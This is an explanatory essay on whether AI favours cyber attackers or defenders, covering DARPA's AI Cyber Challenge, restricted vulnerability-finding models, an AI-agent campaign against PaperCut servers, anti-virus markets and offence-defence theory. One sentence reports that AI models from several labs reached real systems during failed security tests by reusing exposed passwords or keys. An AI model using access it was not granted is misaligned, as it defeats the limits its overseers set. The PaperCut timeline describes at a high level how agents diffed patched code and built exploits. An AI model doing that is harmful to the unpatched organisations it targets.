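For most of this period, automatic tools could feed random inputs to a program until it crashed, but an expert usually had to work out the cause and write the patch. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether a machine could do the whole job. Teams built systems that used large language models and worked without human help.

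The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source software so that they could measure what share the competing systems found. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Press reports at the time, such as CyberScoop's, gave success rates of 77% and 61% because the organisers had first counted 70 planted flaws.

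These results combine the work of seven systems, so they overstate what a company would get from installing any one of them. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident. The systems did find 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and, as CyberScoop reported, for none of those in C, the language of most operating systems. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws they missed. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes technical advances and unresolved limitations.

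Outside the contest, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, found one in late 2024 in SQLite, a small database program built into many other programs. IBM calls this the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown memory flaw in widely used software. In 2025 Big Sleep found another flaw, which attackers already knew about but had not yet built an exploit for. Developers patched it before any attack began, which defenders rarely manage once attackers know about a flaw.

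Price matters at least as much as speed. The researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network, and his hundred runs cost about $116 in total. In IBM's article, the head of a team that imitates attackers for clients concludes that finding flaws no longer requires the resources of a state, though skill still helps in using them to move through a company's network. The article adds that people can no longer count on serious attackers ignoring obscure open-source components. Defenders have access to the same tools, but most do not yet use them.

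### The restricted models of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. The company kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools. OpenAI similarly restricted its own model, 5.5-Cyber, to trusted firms, according to *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era*, an *Economist* article reprinted in *The Straits Times*.

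A head start like this helps defenders only if they finish repairs before it runs out. OpenAI's 5.5 series appeared soon after Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute thought it might be stronger. Many people in the industry expected Chinese and open-source developers to follow quickly.

Finding flaws turned out to be easier than the work that follows. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that the model flagged 23,019 flaws in a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of its findings and confirmed that 90.6% were real. That is a good rate for such a search, but if the sample was typical, more than 2,000 of the reports were wrong, and someone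 has to read every report to identify them.

Repairs lagged far behind discovery. Mostly Serious repeats Anthropic's statement at launch that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. By May the company was saying that progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch, and it later began to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

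Schneier's complaint about the data is fair. Most of the published totals come from a company with a product to sell, and outsiders cannot check how severe the unpatched flaws are. A firmer example comes from Mozilla, which used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox and patched them in a single release. Shi and colleagues' count averages about 180 Firefox flaws a year, so Mozilla fixed roughly a year and a half's worth, if the two counts include the same kinds of flaw. Mozilla said that the model could identify every bug a human could, and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

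This claim expresses the hope that the stock of flaws can be emptied, and it comes from a company with a stake in it. Mozilla controls its own code, employs people to repair it and can send updates straight to its users. Volunteers who maintain open-source components in their spare time may have none of these advantages, and they now receive far more reports. Even for Firefox, the claim covers only the flaws that a human could find, and a later model may find more.

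### The patch gap

A patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the change prevents. Until users install the patch, they are exposed to an attack that few people knew how to carry out before the patch was released. This period is called the patch gap.

The danger depends on how quickly attackers build an exploit compared with how quickly users install the patch. If half of the unpatched users install it each week, an attacker who needs four weeks to build an exploit will find 6% of users still exposed. One who needs four days will find 67% exposed, and one who needs four hours will find 98%.

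Rescorla had worried about this in 2004. He asked when someone who discovers a flaw should report it, given that the announcement itself causes attacks. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of the attacks that follow an announcement, $C_{priv}$ the cost of secret attacks by criminals who found the flaw before anyone announced it, and $p_r$ the chance that criminals would find it on their own. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

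$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, $p_r$ has to exceed 91%. Rescorla thought $p_r$ was usually small, because a program has many flaws and two people searching it will mostly find different ones. He saw little evidence that reporting flaws was worth the effort and suggested spending more on faster patching and on recovery from attacks.

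Birger Toedtmann, in a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla (2004), objected that the calculation left out automated, large-scale attacks because it assumed a small group exploiting a secret flaw by hand. AI strengthens that objection. Two people who run similar models over the same code are more likely to find the same flaw, which raises $p_r$, and automation raises $C_{priv}$. Both changes favour reporting, but AI also helps attackers turn a patch into an exploit, which raises $C_{pub}$. The case for finding flaws now depends even more on how fast people install patches.

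### The PaperCut campaign

In late summer 2026 an attacker used AI agents to exploit the patch gap on a large scale, and the security company GreyNoise recorded the attack almost minute by minute. The target was PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage their printers. Its maker published an urgent warning on 27 August and, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, issued emergency patches the same day. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) notes that somebody was already attacking customers by then, so the flaws had begun in what Rescorla called private exploitation.

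Four days later a different campaign began, run by someone GreyNoise thinks was probably a Russian speaker. He used OpenAI's Codex, a program that lets a language model carry out coding tasks, but connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise's timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its warning |
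| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the warning and the versions from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | His agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins, with 11 organisations broken into in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
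| 23:12 | More than 223 PaperCut systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker started with an empty folder and had a working break-in just under four hours later. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation based on files the attacker left behind, also describes how the attacker compared versions and built a tool within hours. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to educational institutions, probably because these are PaperCut's typical customers.

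The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, and a web firewall run by Cloudflare stopped him in at least one case. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that ordinary precautions still work. The figure of 12 is weak support for this, however, because he did not follow up on every break-in, and some of the other networks may have been just as vulnerable. His agents also broke into nine servers in South Africa, one of 28 countries he had told them to avoid.

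One campaign cannot show how much of the speed came from AI, since nobody timed a skilled person doing the same work without it. Older figures suggest that attackers used to spread their effort over a longer period. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its announcement. At that pace, half of the attacks in the first 100 days would occur in the first 25. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker compromised about half of the servers within 15 hours of starting the mass attack. This compares one attacker with many, so the gap is better evidence of what a single person can now do than of how attacks as a whole have changed.

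### Whether AI favours the attacker

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning. An exploit either works or fails, and AI agents do well on tasks with such clear results because they can keep trying until they succeed. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, since a quiet network may be secure or may have an intruder nobody has noticed.

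Failure also tends to be worse for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails usually loses little and tries the next target. Defenders work on systems that people are using, so a bad patch may cut off every remote worker and a bad firewall rule may stop a company from trading. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He added that directors whose computers go down may not much care whether an intruder or a defender's mistake was responsible, but only the defender is there to take the blame.

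His argument is strongest for the last step, installing changes on live systems, and much weaker for the first. Developers who search their own code before releasing it put no customers at risk. If an input crashes the old version but not the new one, and the program's usual tests still pass, the repair has probably worked. DARPA's contest relied on this kind of check. Developers can also search first, because nobody outside has seen the new version, and they can read the source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. In the model, searching before release lowers $i$. Halving $i$ shrinks the settled stock as much as doubling $r$ would, and flaws removed before release leave no patch gap because they never reach users.

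That advantage does not extend to code already in use, such as the print server in a school without security staff. There the defender depends on someone installing an update, and that person has the worries Chismon describes. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging any automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Restarting one laptop, which can be undone, is a better candidate for automation than reconfiguring a hospital's network.

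Computer Weekly describes a more ambitious NCSC plan, from July 2026, for pairs of AI agents, one probing for weaknesses and the other defending against them, possibly without human intervention. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have also published advice on how AI can help defenders, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces. Chismon accepts that the research could succeed but warns organisations against waiting for it.

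By late September 2026, nobody had observed the expected wave of attacks. Martin reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. This would be consistent with defenders using their head start, but the evidence is weak. The record number of patches could reflect a jump in $r$, or equally a jump in $i$ if companies are shipping more code. Attacks may also go unnoticed for months, and, as with PaperCut, hundreds of organisations can remain exposed four days after a patch becomes available.

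Some break-ins need no software flaw. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that went wrong, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

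## The market for anti-virus protection

Most households and companies do not search for flaws in the software they run, and many install patches late. They rely on commercial anti-virus software, which now deals with every kind of malicious program despite its name. Customers have trouble telling good protection from bad, so the market may not reward the vendors whose products catch the most.

### Why buyers cannot judge protection

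The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. In Anderson's example in *Why Information Security is Hard*, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good, but buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will pay $2,000, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

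Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that bad security products tend to drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. If an anti-virus program has raised no alarm for a year, its owner can't tell whether the program missed malware or there was none to catch. Even after a break-in, the owner rarely learns whether a rival product would have stopped it. A vendor that spends more on detection therefore struggles to charge more for its product.

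Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with Akerlof's market for lemons, because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas sellers of security are as ill-informed as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The objection is partly right, because a vendor knows which samples its product catches but not how much malware has slipped past without anyone noticing. Either way, price is a poor guide to quality, so someone has to measure it.

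Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and SE Labs run many products against the same malware and publish the scores. Anderson warns that such work can suffer when vendors pay for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government relied on the results and did the evaluations itself. A later European scheme had vendors pay, which encouraged them to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Many anti-virus laboratories also earn money from the vendors they test, although vendors can't negotiate their scores in private if every product faces the same published test.

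A bigger difficulty is that the scores are nearly identical. In April 2022 AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products 6 out of 6 and the other three at least 5.5. It reported an industry average detection rate of 99.8% on new malware. Either almost every product is excellent or the tests are too easy to separate them.

### Eight products and 100,000 files

*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, run at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Navy. Four vendors had entered machine-learning products in a Navy prize competition. The researchers added two signature-based products for comparison, a detector that watches network traffic, and a vendor's stand-alone learned detector. The vendors stayed anonymous. The researchers tested each product on the same 100,000 files. Half were malicious, including about 1,000 programs that nobody had seen before.

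For every file, the researchers started a fresh simulated Windows computer with the product installed, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds, opened it and waited again. The 800,000 trials would have taken one computer about four and a half years. The researchers ran some 2,000 simulated computers at once and finished testing each product in 15 hours.

| Product | Method | Detection rate, all malware | Known malicious programs | New malicious programs | Modelled cost per computer, first year |
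|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | Learned | 45% | 81% | 46% | $332,000 |
| Tool 2 | Learned | 47% | 88% | 40% | $312,000 |
| Tool 3 | Learned | 51% | 60% | 38% | $291,000 |
| Tool 4 | Learned | 46% | 71% | 28% | $333,000 |
| Baseline 1 | Signatures | 49% | 68% | 4% | $357,000 |
| Baseline 2 | Signatures | 65% | 77% | 4% | $206,000 |
| Network detector | Learned | 79% | 91% | 59% | Not modelled |
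| Stand-alone detector | Learned | 60% | 94% | 60% | Not modelled |

Signatures detected known malware well but missed almost all new malware, of which the learned detectors caught roughly ten times as much. The overall detection rates are lower than the rates for known programs because several products ignored other kinds of file. Three of the eight products flagged none of the 3,977 malicious PDFs.

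In the test, at least 98.8% of each product's alarms were correct, but half the files were malicious. For their cost model, the researchers assumed that a real computer encounters 50,000 files a year, of which only 1.16% are malicious. At that rate, Tool 1 would raise about 260 correct alarms and 193 false ones a year, so only 57% of its alarms would be correct.

The cost model assigns $35 to investigating an alarm, $140 to cleaning up after a real attack, and up to $1,000 in damage to undetected malware, with the damage growing quickly once the malware runs. It also counts subscription fees and the computing power each product uses, but these were small compared with the damage. Baseline 2, which relies on signatures, was the cheapest of the six products in the model because it caught the most malware and did so within seconds.

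A loss of $206,000 a year on one office computer is unrealistic. Bridges and colleagues call the model a worst case because a real company can block a malicious file on every machine once one machine has recognised it. They also tested a higher cost for new malware. If 1% of malware were new and each new program could do about $35,500 of damage, the learned products would start to overtake both signature products. The best purchase therefore depends on how common and how costly new malware is, which they could not measure.

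The products also had no internet connection during the test, so they could not use cloud reputation services, and the researchers did not check that each malicious file behaved as its author intended. Detection rates near 50% therefore probably understate how well these products work on a connected computer. They are still so far below 99.8% that a buyer should not read either figure as the chance that a product will stop the next attack.

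### Selling updates

A signature scanner that catches 4% of new malware is worth little without constant updates, so vendors sell annual subscriptions instead of charging once for the program. This gives them an income as long as new threats keep appearing, and it has fed a long-standing suspicion that they would rather not see the arms race end.

Some evidence supports a mild version of this suspicion. People who sell security gain from alarming estimates of crime. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* reports that one firm put the yearly cost of cybercrime at about $1 trillion in 2019, while another predicted $6 trillion by 2021. Some years earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for an independent study because sceptics thought previous ones had exaggerated the problem. A vendor also earns nothing directly from the arrest of a virus writer, which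 protects its rivals' customers as much as its own.

Although the market gives anti-virus vendors too little reason to end the arms race, it does not give them a reason to prolong it on purpose. Criminals have ample reason to write malware without encouragement from vendors, and vendors have helped to shut down services that kept the race going. Researchers at Trend Micro, an anti-virus company, spent more than five years investigating Scan4You, a service that virus writers used, and passed some of their findings to the FBI. The industry as a whole might lose if malware disappeared, but a single company that found a far better detector would gain by selling it before a competitor did. The lemons problem weakens that incentive, because customers might not recognise the better detector, but does not reverse it.

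### Protection that comes with the computer

Microsoft has included a full anti-virus program, now called Microsoft Defender, in Windows since Windows 8 in 2012. It costs nothing extra and runs by default unless the owner installs another product. New viruses on home computers cost Microsoft money and embarrass it instead of bringing in subscription income, although the company sells more elaborate versions of Defender to businesses.

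Free protection reaches people who would never have paid for it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that users might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Users ignore this harm because it falls on someone else. Turning protection on by default fixes much of this problem without having to persuade them.

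Microsoft includes Defender free with Windows, so companies that sell protection have to convince buyers that a paid product catches more. Buyers can't check that, which gives vendors an incentive to compete on extras that customers can see, such as password managers. Defender is also the obvious product for attackers to try to evade first, because most Windows computers have it and anyone can test an attack against a copy.

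### Testing malware before release

As Moni and colleagues pointed out, vendors cannot stop attackers from testing malware against products on sale, so the attacker moves last. But buying and maintaining dozens of products is tedious, and testing on the public scanning website VirusTotal is risky. VirusTotal keeps uploaded files and shares them with the industry, which gives defenders a sample of the malware.

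Criminals therefore built private versions of VirusTotal, known as counter-antivirus services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Scan4You let users upload files anonymously and promised not to pass anything to the anti-virus community.

The FBI arranged the arrest of Scan4You's two main suspects in Latvia in May 2017, and the service went offline. A jury in Virginia convicted one of them, Ruslans Bondars, the following year, and he was later sentenced to 14 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*).

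Other services filled the gap, and by 2025 AVCheck was one of the largest in the world. Its administrators also ran or worked closely with sites that sold crypting, which disguises a malicious program so that scanners miss it. A customer could disguise a program, test it and repeat. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck.net, Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz (The Record, *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*). American investigators had made undercover purchases, and prosecutors allege links between the services and known ransomware groups (U.S. Department of Justice, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*).

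The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* also describes a fake AVCheck login page that warned users when they tried to sign in. Users then had to consider that the police might be running the next such service. Dutch officers arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport in January 2026 on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

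These operations make testing more expensive and increase attackers' fear of getting caught, but attackers can still install the anti-virus products on a private machine and test their malware there. Malware that passes every test one day may still be detected after the next day's update, so it also matters how long a new version stays undetected.

### When a new variant pays

Suppose that a criminal pays $20 to produce a variant, meaning a freshly disguised copy of the same malware, and to test it. The variant infects 10 machines an hour and earns $1 from each, until the anti-virus companies recognise it and it stops earning. After $t$ hours, the profit in dollars is

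$$10t - 20$$

The criminal breaks even at two hours:

| Hours until detection | Machines infected | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10 | −$10 |
| 2 | 20 | $20 | $0 |
| 6 | 60 | $60 | $40 |
| 24 | 240 | $240 | $220 |

If defenders reliably recognise new variants after 90 minutes, each variant still infects 15 machines, but the criminal loses $5 on it and has no reason to make another. Faster detection can therefore end this kind of attack without preventing every infection.

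In general, a variant that costs $c$ dollars, infects $n$ machines an hour and earns $v$ dollars from each breaks even after $c/(nv)$ hours. Besides working faster, defenders can lengthen this time by closing testing services, which raises $c$, or by blocking infections from the start, which lowers $n$. A product that blocks half of them doubles the break-even time to four hours. Automation shortens it; if software cut the cost of a variant from $20 to $2, the criminal would break even after 12 minutes.

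The relevant delay is the time a vendor takes to notice a variant its product misses and send out an update. This is much longer than the detection times in the Oak Ridge test, where most products took seconds to flag a file they could already recognise.

The example also depends on each victim being worth little, as in mass-market crime, where fast detection works best. If one machine in a company's network is worth $1,000 to a ransomware group, the first victim covers the cost of 50 variants, and detection after an hour comes far too late.

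### One defence for everyone, or many

Anti-virus companies speed up detection by exchanging samples and drawing on common collections such as VirusTotal's, so when one company recognises a variant, the others soon can too. In the example, this sharing shortens $t$ for every customer.

Sharing also makes products alike, because detectors that learn from the same samples are likely to have the same blind spots. A disguise that gets past one may then get past most of them. In the Oak Ridge figures, about 23% of the new malicious programs got past all eight products, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the products had made their mistakes independently. This may be because the detectors resemble each other or because some malware shows few signs of being malicious.

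The products still differed enough that combining them helped. The best single detector caught 60% of the new programs, while the eight together caught about 77%. Bridges and colleagues report that the network detector found 86 that no other product caught, and that the two signature products added none. In an earlier study by Bridges's group, each detector alone caught between 34% and 55%, and pairing any network detector with any detector on the computer itself raised the rate to about 60%.

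Variety in anti-virus products across the population also helps defenders. Suppose ten equally popular products protect the machines in the example, and a disguise works against only one. The variant then reaches one machine an hour instead of ten, and its break-even time rises from two hours to 20. This is Cohen's old point about variety, expressed in terms of money. It also explains why testing services are valuable to criminals, who can use them to find which products still catch the variant and keep adjusting it until none do.

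Running several products on one computer slows it down and adds their false alarms together. Zhu and colleagues, whose work Bridges and colleagues summarise, found a more efficient way to combine them. They tracked the verdicts of about 70 detection engines on VirusTotal for more than a year. Individual engines' verdicts changed from day to day, but labelling a file malicious when at least a set number of engines flagged it gave accurate and stable results. Defenders get the most from using different detection methods and sharing the results quickly, because if they share the methods themselves, attackers need to evade only one set of methods.

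### What defence costs and what crime earns

Britain's Ministry of Defence received an independent study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in 2012. It separated old crimes that now happen online, such as tax fraud, from crimes whose methods have changed, such as card fraud, and from crimes that exist only because of computers. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, roughly estimates that tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crime cost about 10 cents. Spending on defence came to about $100 per person.

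The gap between what defenders spent and what attackers earned was most striking for spam. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the network of hijacked machines behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Even if the rest of the spam earned money at the same rate, defenders spent over a hundred times what spammers made.

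Comparing $100 with 10 cents overstates the imbalance, because the same defences also protect people from online bank and card fraud. Once those losses are included, defence costs a few times as much as the crime. The comparison also doesn't show that the money is wasted, since criminals might earn much more without the defences. And criminals' income understates the harm they do, because deleting a company's files may earn a thief nothing but cost the company a great deal.

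Anderson and colleagues repeated the work in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached much the same result, although phones had replaced PCs as most people's main device and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had grown, but more slowly than card sales. Both sides were still spending and losses were fairly steady relative to the size of the economy, so by this measure the contest looked balanced. Both studies predate much of the growth in ransomware, so the balance may have shifted since.

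Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quotes a recommendation to spend less in anticipation of crime, on things like anti-virus software and firewalls, and more on responding to it. The researchers who made it thought governments were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure that other criminals use. The testing services Scan4You and AVCheck were infrastructure of this kind. Closing a testing service makes work for all of its customers, at least until they find another, whereas one anti-virus update stops one family of malware.

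## What military theory says about offence and defence

In the contest over spam, attacking was apparently much easier than defending. Military scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance, and they were studying its effects on rival states long before anyone applied the idea to computers.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Even peaceful states face this security dilemma. No world government protects them, so each state arms itself, and its weapons frighten its neighbours. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same navy could also raid any country with a coast.

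He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He measured this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. If it can spend less, an arms race tends to die out, because each side can answer the other's additions with smaller ones.

The other is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so it threatens the neighbour much less than a mobile army does. Tanks are ambiguous, because they led the German invasion of France in 1940 but could also have cut it off if the French had kept enough in reserve. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

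| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and gain by striking first. Arms races are likely. | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be secure at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | Aggression is possible, but the purchase of offensive weapons gives warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

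Jervis thought the top right case had been the most common in history. European leaders before 1914 believed they were in the top left one. They expected short, decisive wars, so they built up arms and planned to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* later disputed part of this picture with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier, as Jervis would expect, but worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Any measure of a rivalry should therefore count what each side spends preparing for attacks as well as what it loses to them,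 as Anderson and colleagues did when they estimated the cost of cybercrime.

### Which case fits computer security

Tools for finding software flaws belong in the top row, because the same program run on the same code produces a list of flaws that a developer can use for repairs and a criminal for break-ins. Anthropic could not make Mythos Preview useful only to defenders, so it chose who could use it. Patches are more like forts, since nobody can break into a computer by installing one. Attackers can, however, study a patch to learn where the flaw was.

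Which side has the advantage depends on the defender. Mozilla was closer to having it because it could search its own code and send repairs straight to its users. Attackers had the advantage over schools that had not yet patched PaperCut.

Jervis's question about cost applies to crime, but his argument about fear applies less well. He noted that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. A bank that repairs its software does not make thieves feel unsafe, so they have no reason to attack it in self-defence.

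The dilemma does exist between states. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, points out that a state may break into a rival's network only to gather intelligence for its own defence. The rival can easily mistake this for preparation for sabotage, because the techniques are the same. States that stockpile flaws for later attacks also leave their own infrastructure exposed to anyone else who finds those flaws.

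### Radar and chaff

A close wartime parallel to detection and evasion is the contest between German radar and British bombers in the Second World War. The bombers came at night, so Germany relied on radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The Würzburg sets that directed guns and fighters used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres. A strip of foil half that long strongly reflects these waves, and a cloud of strips produces echoes like those of an aircraft.

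1. **1942.** The British had the strips ready, under the code name Window. The modern name is chaff. Commanders held them back for over a year, because the Germans could copy the idea and use it against British radar. The Germans had made the same discovery and kept it secret for the same reason.
2. **July 1943.** Nearly 800 bombers dropped Window on the way to Hamburg and filled the German screens with false echoes. The British lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city.
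3. **Summer and autumn 1943.** German pilots hunted by eye over the target, in the light of searchlights and fires. Controllers stopped guiding one fighter to one bomber and broadcast the position of the whole bomber formation instead. Engineers also modified the Würzburg sets to pick out echoes that moved faster than drifting foil, with partial success.
4. **Winter 1943–44.** Germany fitted its night fighters with a new radar, SN-2, whose wavelength of over three metres made the short strips almost useless. In March 1944 the British lost about 95 of 795 bombers on a raid on Nuremberg, although moonlight also helped the defenders.
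5. **July 1944.** A German crew landed in England by mistake with an SN-2 set on board. The British examined it and began dropping longer strips that disrupted it.

Window, the foil that Allied bombers dropped, left the aircraft visible to radar but added so many false echoes that any one echo was unlikely to be an aircraft. This deliberately created Axelsson's base-rate problem. The Germans could not filter out the false echoes by raising a detection threshold, because those echoes were as strong as the real ones. They had to measure something else, such as speed, or use a wavelength that the foil did not match. Anti-virus companies made a similar change when they moved from examining the appearance of files to examining their behaviour.

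The lead changed hands three times in about a year, so this contest was cycling. As with viruses, attackers could not disguise everything, because a bomber has to fly to its target while foil drifts with the wind.

### Richardson's equations

Techniques can keep changing while the amount each side spends settles down. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, described when that happens with two equations, in which $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' levels of arms:

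$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The numbers $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, $a$ and $b$ how much the expense of its own arms holds it back, and $g$ and $h$ its grievances. Neither side changes its level when both rates are zero, which gives

$$x = \frac{kh + bg}{ab - kl} \qquad\qquad y = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}$$

With positive reactions and grievances, the two sides reach these levels only if $ab$ exceeds $kl$, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose that $a = b = g = h = 1$ and both sides start with nothing. If $k = l = 0.5$, then $ab = 1$ and $kl = 0.25$, and both sides settle at $1.5/0.75 = 2$. If $k = l = 1.2$, then $kl = 1.44$ and spending grows without limit:

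| Time | Each side's arms, $k = l = 0.5$ | Each side's arms, $k = l = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 268 |

In the left-hand case, an extra dollar spent by one side eventually leads the other to spend 50 cents more, which leads the first to add 25 cents, and so on. This illustrates Jervis's argument about cheap defence. In the right-hand case, each response is larger than the last. Spending can also settle at a very high level. At $k = l = 0.9$, for example, both sides stop at 10. Jervis thought that Richardson's theory fitted the years before the First World War well, because each side's defence budget then reacted sharply to increases in the other's.

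The steady spending and losses that Anderson and colleagues found in cybercrime would fit the case where $ab$ exceeds $kl$, but they are weak support for the model because they would also fit companies that set their security budgets without considering attackers. The model fits criminals even less well, because Richardson's rivals always arm more when the other side does, while a criminal whose variants stop making money may give up. Richardson's rivals also don't plan ahead, and two sides that each keep choosing the best reply to the other may cycle through the same choices instead of settling.

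### What happens when both sides invest more

Jervis treated the balance as a feature of a period's technology and geography. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether it also changes when both sides simply spend more. Their model of software flaws contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the expected number is

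$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different software flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more to use. As their effort grows, the defender finds most of the flaws, leaving few that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in land invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line where an invader can concentrate, while a large enough one can hold every point. In both cases, the balance shifts toward the defender once it can cover nearly all of the front or the program.

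Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim about the later stage requires defenders to find nearly every flaw. An attacker may need only one, and in the table the expected number available to the attacker falls back below one only when defenders have found 99 out of 100. The simple model also adds no new flaws during the search, and they say that defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them. It further assumes that a flaw is no longer dangerous once the defender has found it. In the PaperCut campaign, both sides knew about the flaws, and the attacker still broke into hundreds of servers.

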